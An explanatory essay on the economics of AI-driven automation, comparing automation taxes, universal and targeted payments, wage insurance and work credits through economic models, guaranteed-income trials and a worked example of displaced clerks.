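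Suppose the government pays everyone 0.10, whether or not they have lost work. A worker who keeps her task then has 1.10 instead of 1, and if AI takes it over, she has 0.40 instead of 0.30. Losing the task still leaves her with 0.70 less, so a layoff removes as much spending as before and the firm makes the same decision.

In the model, a universal payment adds a constant to the industry's sales. It raises every firm's profit by the same amount at every rate of automation, so it doesn't change which rate is most profitable. A proportional profit tax doesn't change it either, because it takes the same share of profit at every rate.

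Now suppose only displaced workers receive the 0.10. A displaced worker's income falls from 1 to 0.40, so she loses 0.60 instead of 0.70, and the spending lost per task drops from 0.35 to 0.30.

| Payment of 0.10 per person | Rate firms choose | Cooperative rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| To everyone | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| To displaced workers only | 66% | 40% | 26 points |

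The targeted payment doesn't slow automation either, and firms automate slightly more because their own lost sales are smaller. The excess still shrinks, because each layoff does less damage and more automation is therefore worth having. Cash can make excessive automation less harmful, but in this model only a higher cost of automating makes firms automate less.

A universal payment could even widen the gap slightly. Extra spending raises profits, which attracts new firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. If the number of firms in the example rose from seven to ten, the gap would grow from 30 to 31.5 points.

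Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the conclusion follows from the assumption. He argues that a regular payment would help people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, so it would raise η as well as sales. He also expects people with a secure income to buy more handmade goods and live music, a shift the model cannot represent because it treats human and AI work as identical.

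Santens is right that the result comes from the way Falk and Tsoukalas model the payment, and they warn against treating it as a verdict on every basic income. It is less clear that his mechanisms are strong. Retraining would raise later pay, but someone who waits for a better job earns nothing in the meantime. Santens cites a study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu of Alaska, which has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. They found no effect on total employment and some increase in part-time work. The study is evidence that a modest universal payment doesn't stop people from working, but it doesn't show that people who lose their jobs recover more of their pay.

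Santens also disagrees about the goal. He wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, with taxes paying for a dividend. Falk and Tsoukalas describe basic income as a complement to the automation tax. Both sides could therefore accept a scheme that combines the two but disagree about the tax rate, since Santens would set it to raise money and Falk and Tsoukalas would set it to slow firms down.

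### Is the lost spending really lost?

The gap between 65% and 35% depends on what happens to the money that workers no longer spend. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, that money leaves the industry, and several of their assumptions contribute to this.

#### Lower prices

Firms in the model sell everything they make, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it. In the basic version, AI does each task as well as a person, so automating a task doesn't change output. If customers spend 10% less on the same goods, prices fall by 10%, and customers save the amount that firms lose in revenue.

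The cooperative rate leaves out that saving because it maximises the firms' total profit, as a cartel would. The gap therefore overstates how much the country loses. The saving still doesn't make up for the displaced workers' losses, because their pay has fallen much further than prices.

Falk and Tsoukalas's measure understates the benefit to consumers, which matters more when AI is better than people. Suppose AI produces 1.5 units in a task where a person produces one. Automating 65% of tasks instead of 35% then raises output by about 13%. The cooperative rate stays at 35%, because the extra goods lower prices in proportion and leave total revenue unchanged. Firms in the model choose more than 65%, since each hopes to take customers from its rivals, so Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI widens the gap between the chosen and cooperative rates. They acknowledge the understatement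 and that the result does not mean better AI makes people worse off overall.

#### Owners and other industries

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. The gap narrows when Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some there. If owners spent half of their profits in the industry, as workers do with their pay, Falk and Tsoukalas's formula would put the chosen rate at about 61%, and the gap would still be 26 points. The gap disappears only if owners spend all their profits in the industry.

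That result concerns only one industry. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also buy less from other industries. The workers do buy less, but owners who save 0.70 on a task may spend it on builders, restaurants or holidays, and those industries gain customers. Total spending falls only to the extent that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do and nobody borrows or invests the difference.

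Bayraktar estimates that the net effect across a whole economy is small. For each dollar of automation rents, lower pay for exposed workers takes 2.5 cents out of demand, while owners' spending and higher pay elsewhere put back 2.14 cents. The remaining 0.36 cents would amount to less than 0.04% of national output even if AI rents made up a tenth of it. These figures are calibrated, not measured. The gap would close if higher pay elsewhere put back about 0.86 cents instead of the assumed 0.5 cents.

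#### What central banks can do

The lost spending does more damage if wages are slow to adjust. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and the owners of capital save part of their income. Automation moves income from workers to owners, so people buy less. If interest rates don't respond, firms cut output and jobs as well as prices, even though the economy could produce more than before.

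The central bank can prevent the slump by making borrowing cheaper. In the model, firms then invest heavily in the new machines, and workers' consumption eventually rises although their share of income has fallen. If that share fell from 60% to 55%, for example, output would have to grow by just over 9% before workers as a group earned as much as before.

Fornaro and Wolf identify two difficulties in keeping everyone employed. At first, prices have to rise faster than wages because automation has reduced firms' demand for workers, so workers' pay would buy less. Later, weak consumption could mean that full employment requires an interest rate below zero, which the central bank cannot set. They recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes for both problems. Like an automation tax, these make workers cheaper relative to machines, but they cost the government money instead of raising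 it.

#### Falling wages

Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model also keeps pay at 1 however many people lose their work. If pay fell to 0.80, the saving from AI would be 0.50 instead of 0.70. Firms would then automate 46% of tasks against a cooperative rate of 22%, so the gap would narrow from 30 to 24 points. If pay fell almost to the cost of AI, firms would have nothing to gain from automation because workers would cost about as little as the machines. Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably do not consider that a solution.

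Fixed pay explains part of the waste, though. A firm in the example spends 0.30 on AI to avoid paying 1 in wages. If displaced workers recover 30% of their pay by finding other work, the freed labour is worth 0.30 elsewhere, so the country gains nothing from automating even the first task, before counting the friction or the value of any extra free time. The tax corrects for this as well as for lost customers. Quicker moves into good jobs would also correct for both, which is why Falk and Tsoukalas want some of the revenue to pay for retraining.

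### When firms would rather keep their staff

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so the tax has to stay in place as long as displaced workers fail to recover their pay. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, get a different result by assuming that customers pay more for work people do with AI than for work AI does alone.

In an invented example, a town has law firms, accountants and design studios. A firm that keeps its full team spends $150,000 a year on pay and has 80 cents left from each dollar of sales after paying for AI. A firm that automates spends $50,000 on pay but has 60 cents left. Keeping the team is more profitable if a firm's sales exceed $500,000. Staff spend 60% of their pay in the town, so if every firm cuts its payroll by $100,000, each loses $60,000 of sales.

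| | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other firms keep their teams | $530,000 | $274,000 | $268,000 |
| Other firms automate | $470,000 | $226,000 | $232,000 |

Each firm does best by copying the others. Each earns $274,000 if all keep their teams and $232,000 if all automate, but once all have automated, no firm gains by rehiring alone.

Banerjee and Wang show that this trap can persist even when wages fall, because lower-paid workers also spend less. It can also persist when firms are locally owned, because automated firms pay more of each sales dollar to an AI supplier outside the region. This outflow would matter most for towns and countries that buy their AI from elsewhere.

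The proposed remedy is a temporary payment from firms that have automated to firms that keep their teams. All the money collected is paid out, so the government is left with no revenue. The payments stop once the teams are back, because firms then prefer to keep them. Firms also have to expect this recovery, or they may go on automating. If too few teams are left, rebuilding them costs more than it is worth, and it is better to let automation continue.

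Such a scheme would give poor households jobs rather than cash. Banerjee and Wang's assumption about quality is plausible for a design studio, but few customers care whether a person or a machine read an invoice. Falk and Tsoukalas's version is more likely for clerical work like this, and maintaining clerks' hours would require a lasting tax.

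## What happens in a model economy when the tax is rebated?

Few economists have modelled every step from an automation tax to household spending. Beraja and Zorzi return the revenue to firms, and Falk and Tsoukalas model a single industry without savings. Bayraktar models a whole economy in which firms choose how much to automate, the government taxes automation, and households with different skills and savings receive the revenue.

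### How the model works

Every household has some wealth and one of two skill levels. Without automation, skilled households earn 67% more than low-skilled ones, close to the gap between US workers with a bachelor's degree and those who stopped after high school. Households gain and lose skills at random. They can't insure against this or borrow, so they save when their pay is good and spend their savings when it is bad.

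The model's index of automation is 0 when there is none, and it is not a share of jobs. More automation makes production as a whole more efficient, reduces the paid work of low-skilled households, raises the pay of skilled households and makes existing machinery obsolete sooner. In both main scenarios, it also makes skills harder to gain and easier to lose.

Firms raise the index until a further increase would no longer raise their profit. In the adverse scenario, they stop at 0.526. By the model's formulas, raising the index by another 0.01 would bring a firm about 0.0013 in extra output and save it about 0.0015 in pay, which together roughly equal the 0.0028 cost of adopting the technology. These amounts are in units of output per person. For comparison, a low-skilled household earns 0.671 per period without automation.

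At a tax rate of 0.20, raising the automation index by 0.01 costs a firm an extra 0.002, so firms stop at a lower index. The government collects the tax rate times the index, loses 15% of the revenue and pays out the rest.

Automation rents in the model are the pay that firms save when machines do people's tasks, minus adoption costs and the tax. Households receive 45% of these rents through their investments, in proportion to their wealth. The rest goes outside the household sector, for example to foreign investors.

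To find a steady state, the computer tries a return on capital, calculates how much every household would save at that return, and compares total savings with the capital that firms want. It adjusts the return until the two match. It repeats this for other levels of automation until it finds one that firms have no reason to change.

### Two scenarios

Bayraktar runs the model under two sets of assumptions. The adverse scenario is a stress test in which automation removes most low-skilled work and quickly makes capital obsolete. The productivity-led scenario has larger efficiency gains and less damage, but adopting the technology costs more. At an automation index of 0.5, the assumptions imply the following.

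| Effect of an automation index of 0.5 | Adverse | Productivity-led |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of production | +9% | +22% |
| Paid work per low-skilled household | −80% | −53% |
| Paid work per skilled household | +19% | +42% |
| Capital that wears out each period (6% without automation) | 18.5% | 7% |
| Cost of adoption, in units of output | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Firms then choose how much to automate, and the economy settles into a steady state.

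| | No automation | Adverse | Productivity-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation index | 0 | 0.526 | 0.427 |
| Output | 1.399 | 1.088 | 2.011 |
| Total consumption | 1.246 | 0.609 | 1.474 |
| Capital | 2.540 | 2.036 | 4.144 |
| Pay of a low-skilled household | 0.671 | 0.147 | 0.496 |
| Pay of a skilled household | 1.119 | 1.586 | 2.115 |
| Share of households that are skilled | 50% | 31% | 35% |

The productivity-led scenario resembles the clerk's country, in which output rises and low-paid workers lose pay. If a low-skilled household's pay of 0.671 corresponds to the clerk's $30,000, automation reduces it to about $22,200, compared with $24,000 in the earlier example.

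In the adverse scenario, automation makes the whole country poorer, including people whose pay it raises. The richest skilled households earn 42% more than they would without automation but consume 31% less, because the return on their wealth falls from 13.8% per period to 0.6%. (A period in the model is not a year.) Replacing worn-out capital takes 36% of output, compared with 11% without automation.

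Output falls partly because machines replace so little of the work that people stop doing. In the adverse scenario, the model's formulas imply that low-skilled households do 81% less paid work and that machines take over only about a tenth of the lost work, leaving the rest undone. In the productivity-led scenario, machines take over about 45% of the lost work.

Both scenarios assume that automation makes skills scarcer, although some AI tools help beginners more than experts. Bayraktar therefore tests the opposite assumption while holding automation fixed, and consumption, output and capital all rise substantially. At the adverse scenario's level of automation, about 69% of households would then be skilled under the formula, instead of 31%.

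### What compensation would cost when automation pays off

In the productivity-led scenario, total consumption rises by 0.228. Bayraktar separately measures households with wealth of 1.20 or less, under half the average without automation. The low-skilled households in this group, who make up 16.1% of the population, consume 0.702, compared with 0.844 for the same kind of household without automation.

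Restoring their consumption takes 0.142 per household, or 0.142 × 0.161 = 0.023 for the population as a whole, which is about a tenth of the gain in total consumption. If the government lost 15% of the money before it reached these households, it would have to raise 0.027, or 12% of the gain.

This simple arithmetic ignores how people and firms respond. A tax would reduce automation and therefore the gain, and payments would change how much households save. The arithmetic also assumes that the households spend everything they receive, and that the government can find exactly these households and pay each the same sum.

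Payments cost the government more when they are less precisely targeted. In one of Bayraktar's experiments for the adverse scenario, a targeted rule pays the poorest low-skilled households 2.3 times the average payment. The table shows how much the government would have to raise under three payment rules to give poor low-skilled households 0.142 each in the productivity-led scenario, including the 15% loss.

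| Who receives the money | Revenue needed | Share of the consumption gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only poor low-skilled households | 0.027 | 12% |
| Everyone, with 2.3 times the average for poor low-skilled households | 0.072 | 32% |
| Everyone equally | 0.167 | 73% |

The last two rows overstate the burden on other households, because those households get much of the money back. But the government still has to collect the full amount first, and that amount determines how high the tax must be.

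The figures 0.844 and 0.702 also describe different groups of households. Without automation, 32.8% of households have wealth of 1.20 or less, and with automation only 20.1% do. Some households that would have been poor have moved up, so the average loss among those who remain is not the average loss from automation. However, the pay of every low-skilled household falls by 26%, and compensating only the poorest would leave out the other low-skilled households.

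The government could also protect low-skilled pay by taxing automation heavily enough to stop it. Total consumption would then fall from 1.474 back to 1.246, and capital from 4.144 to 2.540. The country would lose 0.228 of consumption to spare low-skilled workers a total loss of 0.023.

### Tax experiments in the adverse scenario

Bayraktar computes outcomes at several tax rates in the adverse scenario, with equal payments to everyone. Low-skilled pay at the two middle rates is estimated by interpolating between the values reported for nearby levels of automation.

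| Tax rate | Automation index | Total consumption | Revenue | Payment per person | Low-skilled pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.609 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 |
| 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.763 | 0.0393 | 0.0334 | about 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.284 | 0.891 | 0.0567 | 0.0482 | about 0.29 |
| 0.589 | 0 | 1.246 | 0 | 0 | 0.671 |

As the tax increases, revenue rises and then falls to zero, as with the invoice tax. Interpolating linearly between the last two rows gives a peak revenue of about 0.063 at a tax of about 0.30. Each person would then receive about 0.054, not much more than with a tax of 0.20.

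These taxes are heavy. At an index of 0.284, the tax of 0.20 is larger than the cost of adopting one more unit of automation, and it raises about 5% of national output. By comparison, the AI tax in Casar's bill would collect 3% of AI companies' revenue while unemployment is low.

The tax of 0.20 raises little compared with what people have lost. Low-skilled households earn about 0.29 with the tax in place, about 0.38 less than the 0.671 they would earn without automation. An equal payment of 0.048 replaces about 13% of that loss. The targeted rule pays the poorest low-skilled households 0.112, which replaces about 30%.

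| Adverse scenario, with pay of 0.671 scaled to $30,000 | Pay | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Automation, no tax | $6,600 | $0 | $6,600 |
| Tax of 0.20, equal payment | $13,100 | $2,200 | $15,300 |
| Tax of 0.20, targeted payment | $13,100 | $5,000 | $18,100 |

The tax raises the clerk's pay by about $6,500 (about 0.15 in the model's units) because firms automate less. This increase is larger than either payment. Together, the extra pay and the targeted payment replace about half of the $23,400 she lost to automation.

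The payments also contribute little to the increase in total consumption, which rises from 0.609 to 0.891 with the tax and equal payments. At an automation index of 0.284 without any tax, the model's total consumption would be about 0.88. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from reduced automation, and a government that could limit automation by regulation would achieve most of it without collecting any tax.

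The best tax in this scenario is therefore the one that ends automation. Bayraktar measures a policy's effect on welfare as the uniform rise in consumption that would be equally good for households. On average, the tax of 0.20 is equivalent to a rise of 73.5%, and the tax of 0.589 to a rise of 156%. A government would choose the lower tax only if it wanted revenue for its own sake and valued each 0.01 of it as much as a 14.6% rise in everyone's consumption.

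### Does the payment rule matter?

The targeted rule gives each household a weight that shrinks as its wealth and pay rise:

weight = constant × e^(−0.55 × wealth − 2 × pay)

The constant makes the average weight equal to one. At a tax of 0.20, a skilled household gets about an eighth as much as a low-skilled household with the same wealth. Each extra unit of wealth reduces the payment by 42%. The rule depends on pay and wealth, so the government doesn't need to know who lost a job to automation.

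Bayraktar also tests two rebate rules that favour people who already have more, one based on wages and the other on total income. The table compares rules only at the same tax rate, because a higher tax changes automation as well as payments.

| Tax rate | Payment rule | Automation index | Total consumption | Average welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Equal | 0.393 | 0.763 | 40.6% |
| 0.10 | In proportion to pay | 0.400 | 0.759 | 34.3% |
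| 0.10 | In proportion to total income | 0.401 | 0.759 | 34.0% |
| 0.20 | Equal | 0.284 | 0.891 | 73.5% |
| 0.20 | Targeted | 0.284 | 0.899 | 73.5% |

Targeting the payments changes who gets help far more than it changes the size of the economy. The payment to the poorest low-skilled households more than doubles, while the richest skilled households receive 0.004 instead of 0.048. Total consumption rises by less than 1%, from 0.891 to 0.899.

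The two rules produce the same welfare gain, 73.5%, at a tax rate of 0.20, which is suspicious. In this model, an extra unit of consumption raises welfare much more for a poor household than for a rich one, so moving money to the poorest should raise average welfare. At the lower tax rate, where the payments were smaller, shifting them towards people with higher incomes reduced the gain by more than six percentage points. The repeated figure may be a mistake, and it is not good evidence that targeting has no effect on welfare.

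The payment rule also affects saving. At a tax of 0.10, capital is 1.991 with equal payments and 2.102 when payments are proportional to pay. Households probably save less under equal payments because everyone is guaranteed a small income, which reduces the need to save for a loss of skills. Total consumption hardly changes, which suggests that the lower capital does little harm at these payment levels.

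Bayraktar estimates how much a payment supports spending by multiplying it by the marginal propensity to consume out of wealth. For the poorest low-skilled households, the targeted payment gives 0.112 × 0.283 = 0.032, compared with 0.014 for the equal payment. This probably understates the long-run effect of both. The 0.283 is the share a household spends of a one-time addition to its wealth, but these payments arrive every period, and people can safely spend more of an income they expect to continue.

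### Who pays the tax in this model

Each dollar of tax that firms pay reduces automation rents by a dollar. Households own 45% of the rents, so they lose 45 cents of investment income, and owners outside the household sector lose the other 55 cents. The government then pays households 85 cents. If automation stayed the same, households as a group would gain 40 cents, at the expense of the other owners.

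This makes the scheme look better than it would in a country whose own households held all the rents. There, each dollar of tax would cost households a dollar and return 85 cents. The tax could still help the poor, but it would no longer make households as a whole richer before firms respond.

The rents are also too small to cover the tax. By the model's formulas, firms at an automation index of 0.284 earn rents of about 0.044 before tax, and the tax of 0.20 takes 0.057. The owners lose money, yet the firms keep automating because each one counts the productivity improvement as its own gain when it decides how much to automate. Competition then passes that gain on through wages and the return on capital. Real owners who kept losing money would eventually cut back, so the tax would probably raise less than it does in the model.

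Small rents also limit the gains from wider ownership. When Bayraktar raises the share of rents that households own from zero to 60% in the adverse scenario, total consumption rises only from 0.602 to 0.611. The 60% is for households as a group, and the poorest have almost no investments, so they would gain hardly anything unless the government gave them some.

### Why the adverse scenario favours a tax

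The case for stopping automation in the adverse scenario depends heavily on obsolescence. Automation wears out the economy's capital faster, but firms in the model don't take this loss into account when they choose how much to automate. At the start, raising the index by 0.01 destroys an extra 0.00635 of capital each period and brings the firm a gain of 0.00589.

If firms had to pay for the capital they made obsolete, they would not automate at all, because the charge would work like a tax of 0.635, above the 0.589 that ends automation. A separate automation tax would then be unnecessary in the model, even though nothing about low-skilled households had changed.

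Some real automation imposes this kind of cost on others, as when a company makes its rivals' equipment obsolete without compensating them. But a firm that replaces its own machinery bears the loss itself, and the invoice software makes few machines useless. For clerical work, the adverse scenario probably exaggerates both the damage from automation and the benefits of taxing it.

The productivity-led scenario cuts assumed obsolescence by more than 90%, one of several changes Bayraktar chose to represent an optimistic case. A separate comparison with US data places the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

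### The missing experiment

A tax meant to protect poor households while keeping the gains from automation makes sense only if there are gains to keep. In the adverse scenario there are none, since automation lowers output, capital and total consumption. Yet Bayraktar reports positive-revenue taxes only for that scenario, in both the main text and the appendix, despite identifying a positive-revenue tax with targeted transfers as the relevant experiment for the productivity-led scenario. The results therefore don't show whether the tax could protect poor households while keeping the gains.

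To find a level of automation that a government might aim for, Bayraktar scores each outcome with a formula that weights total consumption at 0.6 and the pay of low-skilled households at 1.0. In the productivity-led scenario, the best score comes at an automation index of 0.375, a little below the 0.427 that firms choose.

A tax of about 0.12 would get firms to choose 0.375, according to a rough estimate from the model's formulas. The estimate assumes that capital at that point lies on a straight line between its values with and without automation. The tax would raise about 0.044, leaving 0.037 to pay out after losses.

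If the government could pay only the poor low-skilled households, that would be more than the 0.023 needed to restore their consumption. Under an equal rule, the payment would cover about a quarter of each one's shortfall of 0.142, and under the targeted rule from the adverse scenario, about 60%. The tax would also raise low-skilled pay, but only by about 0.02, because firms automate almost as much as before. Most of the recovery in consumption would therefore have to come from cash, whereas in the adverse scenario most of it comes from higher pay.

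This estimate leaves out how the tax and payments would change saving. It also depends on the high adoption costs in the productivity-led scenario, which rise so steeply with each further step that a tax hardly changes how much firms automate. If adoption were cheaper, as it may be for software that firms rent by the token, the tax base would shrink faster.

Another problem is that the owners of automation rents would pay the tax, and Bayraktar notes that net rents are already negative in the productivity-led scenario without it. Firms save 0.231 in pay and spend 0.278 on adoption, so the owners lose 0.047. With a tax of 0.12, firms would automate less and lose less before tax, but the tax payments would raise the owners' total loss to about 0.06. The country is still much richer, but the gains arrive as higher wages for skilled households and a larger capital stock, not as automation rents.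 A government might find it easier to tax those gains directly.

The results for the poor are also the least precise. The computation uses only 31 levels of wealth, from 0 to 18 in steps of 0.60, and each step is worth nearly a full period of low-skilled pay without automation. The "low-wealth" group in the productivity-led scenario therefore consists of households at only three levels, 0, 0.60 and 1.20. The clerk's savings are worth less than two weeks of her old pay, so the model treats her the same as someone with no savings.

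Bayraktar reports that supply and demand match to within a ten-millionth. That confirms that the computer solved the equations, but not that 31 levels are enough to describe how poor households save and spend. Computational limits also partly determined how households weigh the present against the future. Bayraktar set their discount rate at 15% per period because, with much lower rates, they saved so much that their wealth reached the top of the range.

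The model compares only steady states, so it also leaves out the years in which capital builds up. In the productivity-led scenario, capital has to grow by 63% before consumption reaches its higher level. That investment would come out of output, leaving less to consume in the early years than in the steady state. A government that promised to restore the clerk's consumption at once would need the money before most of the gains had arrived.

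## Should payments go to everyone or only to poor, exposed workers?

In Bayraktar's model, a rule that favours households with low pay and low wealth more than doubles what the poorest receive and hardly changes the size of the economy. Governments rarely use such a rule. They mostly pay everyone the same, pay less as income rises, top up low wages, or insure people against a fall in pay.

### Four ways to divide $68,000

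The government in the clerk's country had $68,000 to pay out after collection costs. So far every clerk has kept some work, which hides the biggest difference between the four designs. Suppose now that two of the twenty clerks have lost their jobs, while the other eighteen earn $25,000 instead of $30,000. Ten other people are cleaners, who have always earned $20,000. The remaining seventy people, including the five owners, have incomes of $50,000 or more.

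- A universal rebate gives each person $680.
- An income-based payment gives each person $4,000 minus 8% of their income, so it ends at $50,000.
- A work credit adds about 12% to pay up to $20,000, stays at its maximum until pay reaches $25,000, and then shrinks to nothing at $50,000.
- Wage insurance gives people who have a job, but earn less than before, about 76% of the difference.

| Payment per person | Universal rebate | Income-based payment | Work credit | Wage insurance |
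|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with no job (2 people) | $680 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Clerk earning $25,000 (18) | $680 | $2,000 | $2,429 | $3,778 |
| Cleaner earning $20,000 (10) | $680 | $2,400 | $2,429 | $0 |
| Everyone else (70) | $680 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The universal rebate reaches everyone, but 70% of the money goes to people with incomes of at least $50,000. It replaces only about 2% of the $30,000 that a jobless clerk has lost. People keep the full rebate when they earn more, so it doesn't change what they gain from an extra hour of work. They may still work a little less because they have more money, which economists call an income effect.

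The income-based payment does the most for a clerk with no job. It misses better-paid people who have lost a lot, such as a programmer whose pay has dropped from $120,000 to $60,000. It also takes back 8 cents of each extra dollar that a cleaner or clerk earns. That rate is low only because the payment is small:

largest payment = withdrawal rate × income at which the payment ends

Guaranteeing $15,000 with the same $50,000 limit would require a withdrawal rate of 30%. If the clerk also paid 25% income tax, she would keep 45 cents of each extra dollar she earned.

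The work credit pays a jobless clerk nothing until she finds work, and then adds up to $2,429 to her wage. Between $25,000 and $50,000, the credit shrinks by about 10 cents for each extra dollar of pay. The US earned income tax credit also rises and then falls with earnings, but Congress designed it mainly for parents. A single worker without children gets at most a few hundred dollars a year, and nothing once she earns more than about $20,000. The clerk lives alone on $25,000, so she would get nothing from the existing credit.

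Of the four, wage insurance is the best for the eighteen clerks who still work and the worst for the cleaners. A jobless clerk gets nothing until she takes a job, so she has a reason to accept even a badly paid one. Once she is working, she gains little from a raise, because at a 76% rate she keeps 24 cents of each extra dollar, before other taxes, until she is back at her old pay.

Universal and targeted payments differ less than they appear to in the table. Suppose the government paid everyone $4,000 and charged a new 8% tax on the first $50,000 of income. Each of the 100 people would end up with the same amount as under the income-based payment, because anyone with $50,000 or more would pay the $4,000 back in tax. The government would pay out $400,000 instead of $68,000, but $332,000 of it would return as tax.

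A universal payment gives people full support sooner after they lose their jobs. If a government based payments on last year's tax return, a newly jobless clerk who had earned $30,000 would get $1,600. The universal version would pay her the full $4,000 at once and collect less tax from her later.

### What 1,000 Americans did with $1,000 a month

The cost of any payment to people without jobs depends heavily on whether cash discourages work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed US evidence, from a trial run with the research organisation OpenResearch. In the trial, 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

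Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. The US government's Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse lists 58% of the sample as employed and 57% as parents. OpenAI, through OpenResearch, paid for $24 million of the nearly $40 million in cash, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, while research grants paid for the data collection and analysis.

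The people who received $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market than the comparison group, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Each dollar of payment reduced the household's other income by about 29 cents, so a household that received $11,400 a year more than a comparison household ended up roughly $8,100 better off.

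The trial by Vivalt and colleagues also bears on Scott Santens's objection to *The AI Layoff Trap*, that a regular income would help people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business. People who received the larger payment took longer to find work, adding 0.8 months to an average spell of 7.8 months without a job. But the jobs they found were no better, and the data rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents. They became more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more. The number of degrees earned did not change significantly, though younger participants may have studied more. Most of the freed time went to leisure.

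That is a setback for Santens's argument, but it doesn't show that the money was wasted. Participants spent more on almost everything, especially everyday goods and services, and they used nearly all of each monthly payment to consume more or work less. This fits the suspicion that Bayraktar's figure of 28 cents in the dollar understates how much poor households spend out of a regular payment.

The trial can't show how a permanent scheme would work. Its participants were all under 41 when they joined, they knew the payments would stop, and nobody's taxes rose to fund them. The researchers also selected participants by income, so the results don't separate out those who had lost work to automation. A 55-year-old clerk whose occupation is shrinking might use the same $1,000 differently.

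Smaller payments have had smaller effects. Vivalt and colleagues cite a programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months, and another that pays low-income new mothers $333 a month. Evaluators found no significant effect on employment in either. In the large trial, participants lost 16 cents of their own earnings per dollar received. At that rate, a $680 rebate would reduce the clerk's earnings by about $110 a year.

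Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the study of Alaska's dividend, argues in *Resilient by Design* that the risk of payments discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs scarce across the whole economy. If two clerks want the same job and one stays at home, the firm can still fill it.

### Does wage insurance get people back to work?

The United States ran a wage insurance scheme for years inside Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It paid half the gap between old and new pay to laid-off workers aged 50 or older. According to the Century Foundation, it paid at most $10,000 over two years and covered only people earning up to $50,000.

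Workers who lost a job at 50 qualified for the scheme, while otherwise similar workers who lost one at 49 did not. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested the scheme by comparing people on either side of this cutoff, using linked census and employer records. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run. The scheme also paid for itself, which is possible when people return to work sooner and so pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

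Critics worry that the top-up encourages people to settle for bad jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, accept the theory but find the evidence reassuring. They cite an earlier study in which eligible workers were more likely to have jobs, while their long-run earnings were not notably different from those of other workers. Eligible workers could still have earned more in total, because someone who starts work six months earlier has six more months of pay, even if her later yearly pay is the same.

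These results are more encouraging than those of the cash trial, but they apply to a narrow group. Everyone near the cut-off was about 50 and had lost a job to trade, so the economists could not observe how 30-year-old office workers would respond. A scheme open to millions might also lower wages, since employers who know the government will cover half the gap can offer less.

The two-year limit matters more for the clerk. Suppose she loses her $30,000 job at 55 and finds one that pays $20,000. The insurance pays half the gap, or $5,000 a year, so she receives $10,000 over two years. If her pay never recovers and she retires at 65, she will have lost $100,000, and the insurance will have replaced a tenth of it. US factory workers hit by imports often had losses that lasted this long. If she instead keeps her old job with shorter hours, as in the original example, she gets nothing under the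 US rules, because the insurance starts with a layoff.

The programme's authorisation has lapsed, and Dynan and colleagues note that people who lost jobs after June 30, 2022 cannot claim. *Wage insurance* (2016), by Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution, presented the idea as one both US parties could support. Litan has since proposed "transition insurance" for workers displaced by AI, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

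Insurance appeals to people who worry about budgets because it would cost far less than paying everyone. As a rough example, if AI displaced 16 million US workers and each lost $6,000 a year, covering half of every loss would cost $48 billion a year. Paying everyone in the country the same $3,000 would cost about $1 trillion.

The government could also spend the money on training. Trade Adjustment Assistance spent an average of $13,623 on each person it trained, according to The Century Foundation, so the clerk's country could train about five people with its $68,000. Dynan and colleagues say US training programmes have a mixed record. The best ones screen applicants and teach skills that local employers need. One study of the trade programme found that its training and other support raised earnings for most of a decade, but the gain had faded by the end of the decade, possibly because technology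 kept changing which skills were in demand.

### Work credits and basic income in economic models

Trials cannot measure how a payment affects a whole economy, so economists compare designs in models. Tyers and Zhou (2023), in *Automation and inequality with taxes and transfers*, model a future in which the population grows and technology shifts income from low-skilled workers to capital. This risks high unemployment. Productivity growth at twice its pace since 1990 would limit the unemployment, but the inequality would remain. In their model, a broader version of the US earned income tax credit, paid for with a consumption tax, does better than the forms of universal basic income they tried.

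This supports work credits in a world where people could find jobs if work paid enough. But the model is deliberately simple, and the verdict depends partly on the standard used to judge policies. The earlier paper *Automation, Taxes and Transfers with International Rivalry* (Tyers and Zhou, 2018) modelled six world regions and judged policies by several standards, including the sum of everyone's gains in money, national output, and a Rawlsian standard that puts low-skilled households first. Tax-financed work credits mostly came out ahead only by the Rawlsian standard. By the other standards, encouraging automation was the best choice, even when automation only shifted demand away from low-skilled workers.

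Guerreiro and colleagues' work on robot taxes points the other way. In the version of their model with a lump-sum rebate, robots eventually do routine work so cheaply that keeping people in it is wasteful. A credit that paid people to stay in routine work would prolong that waste.

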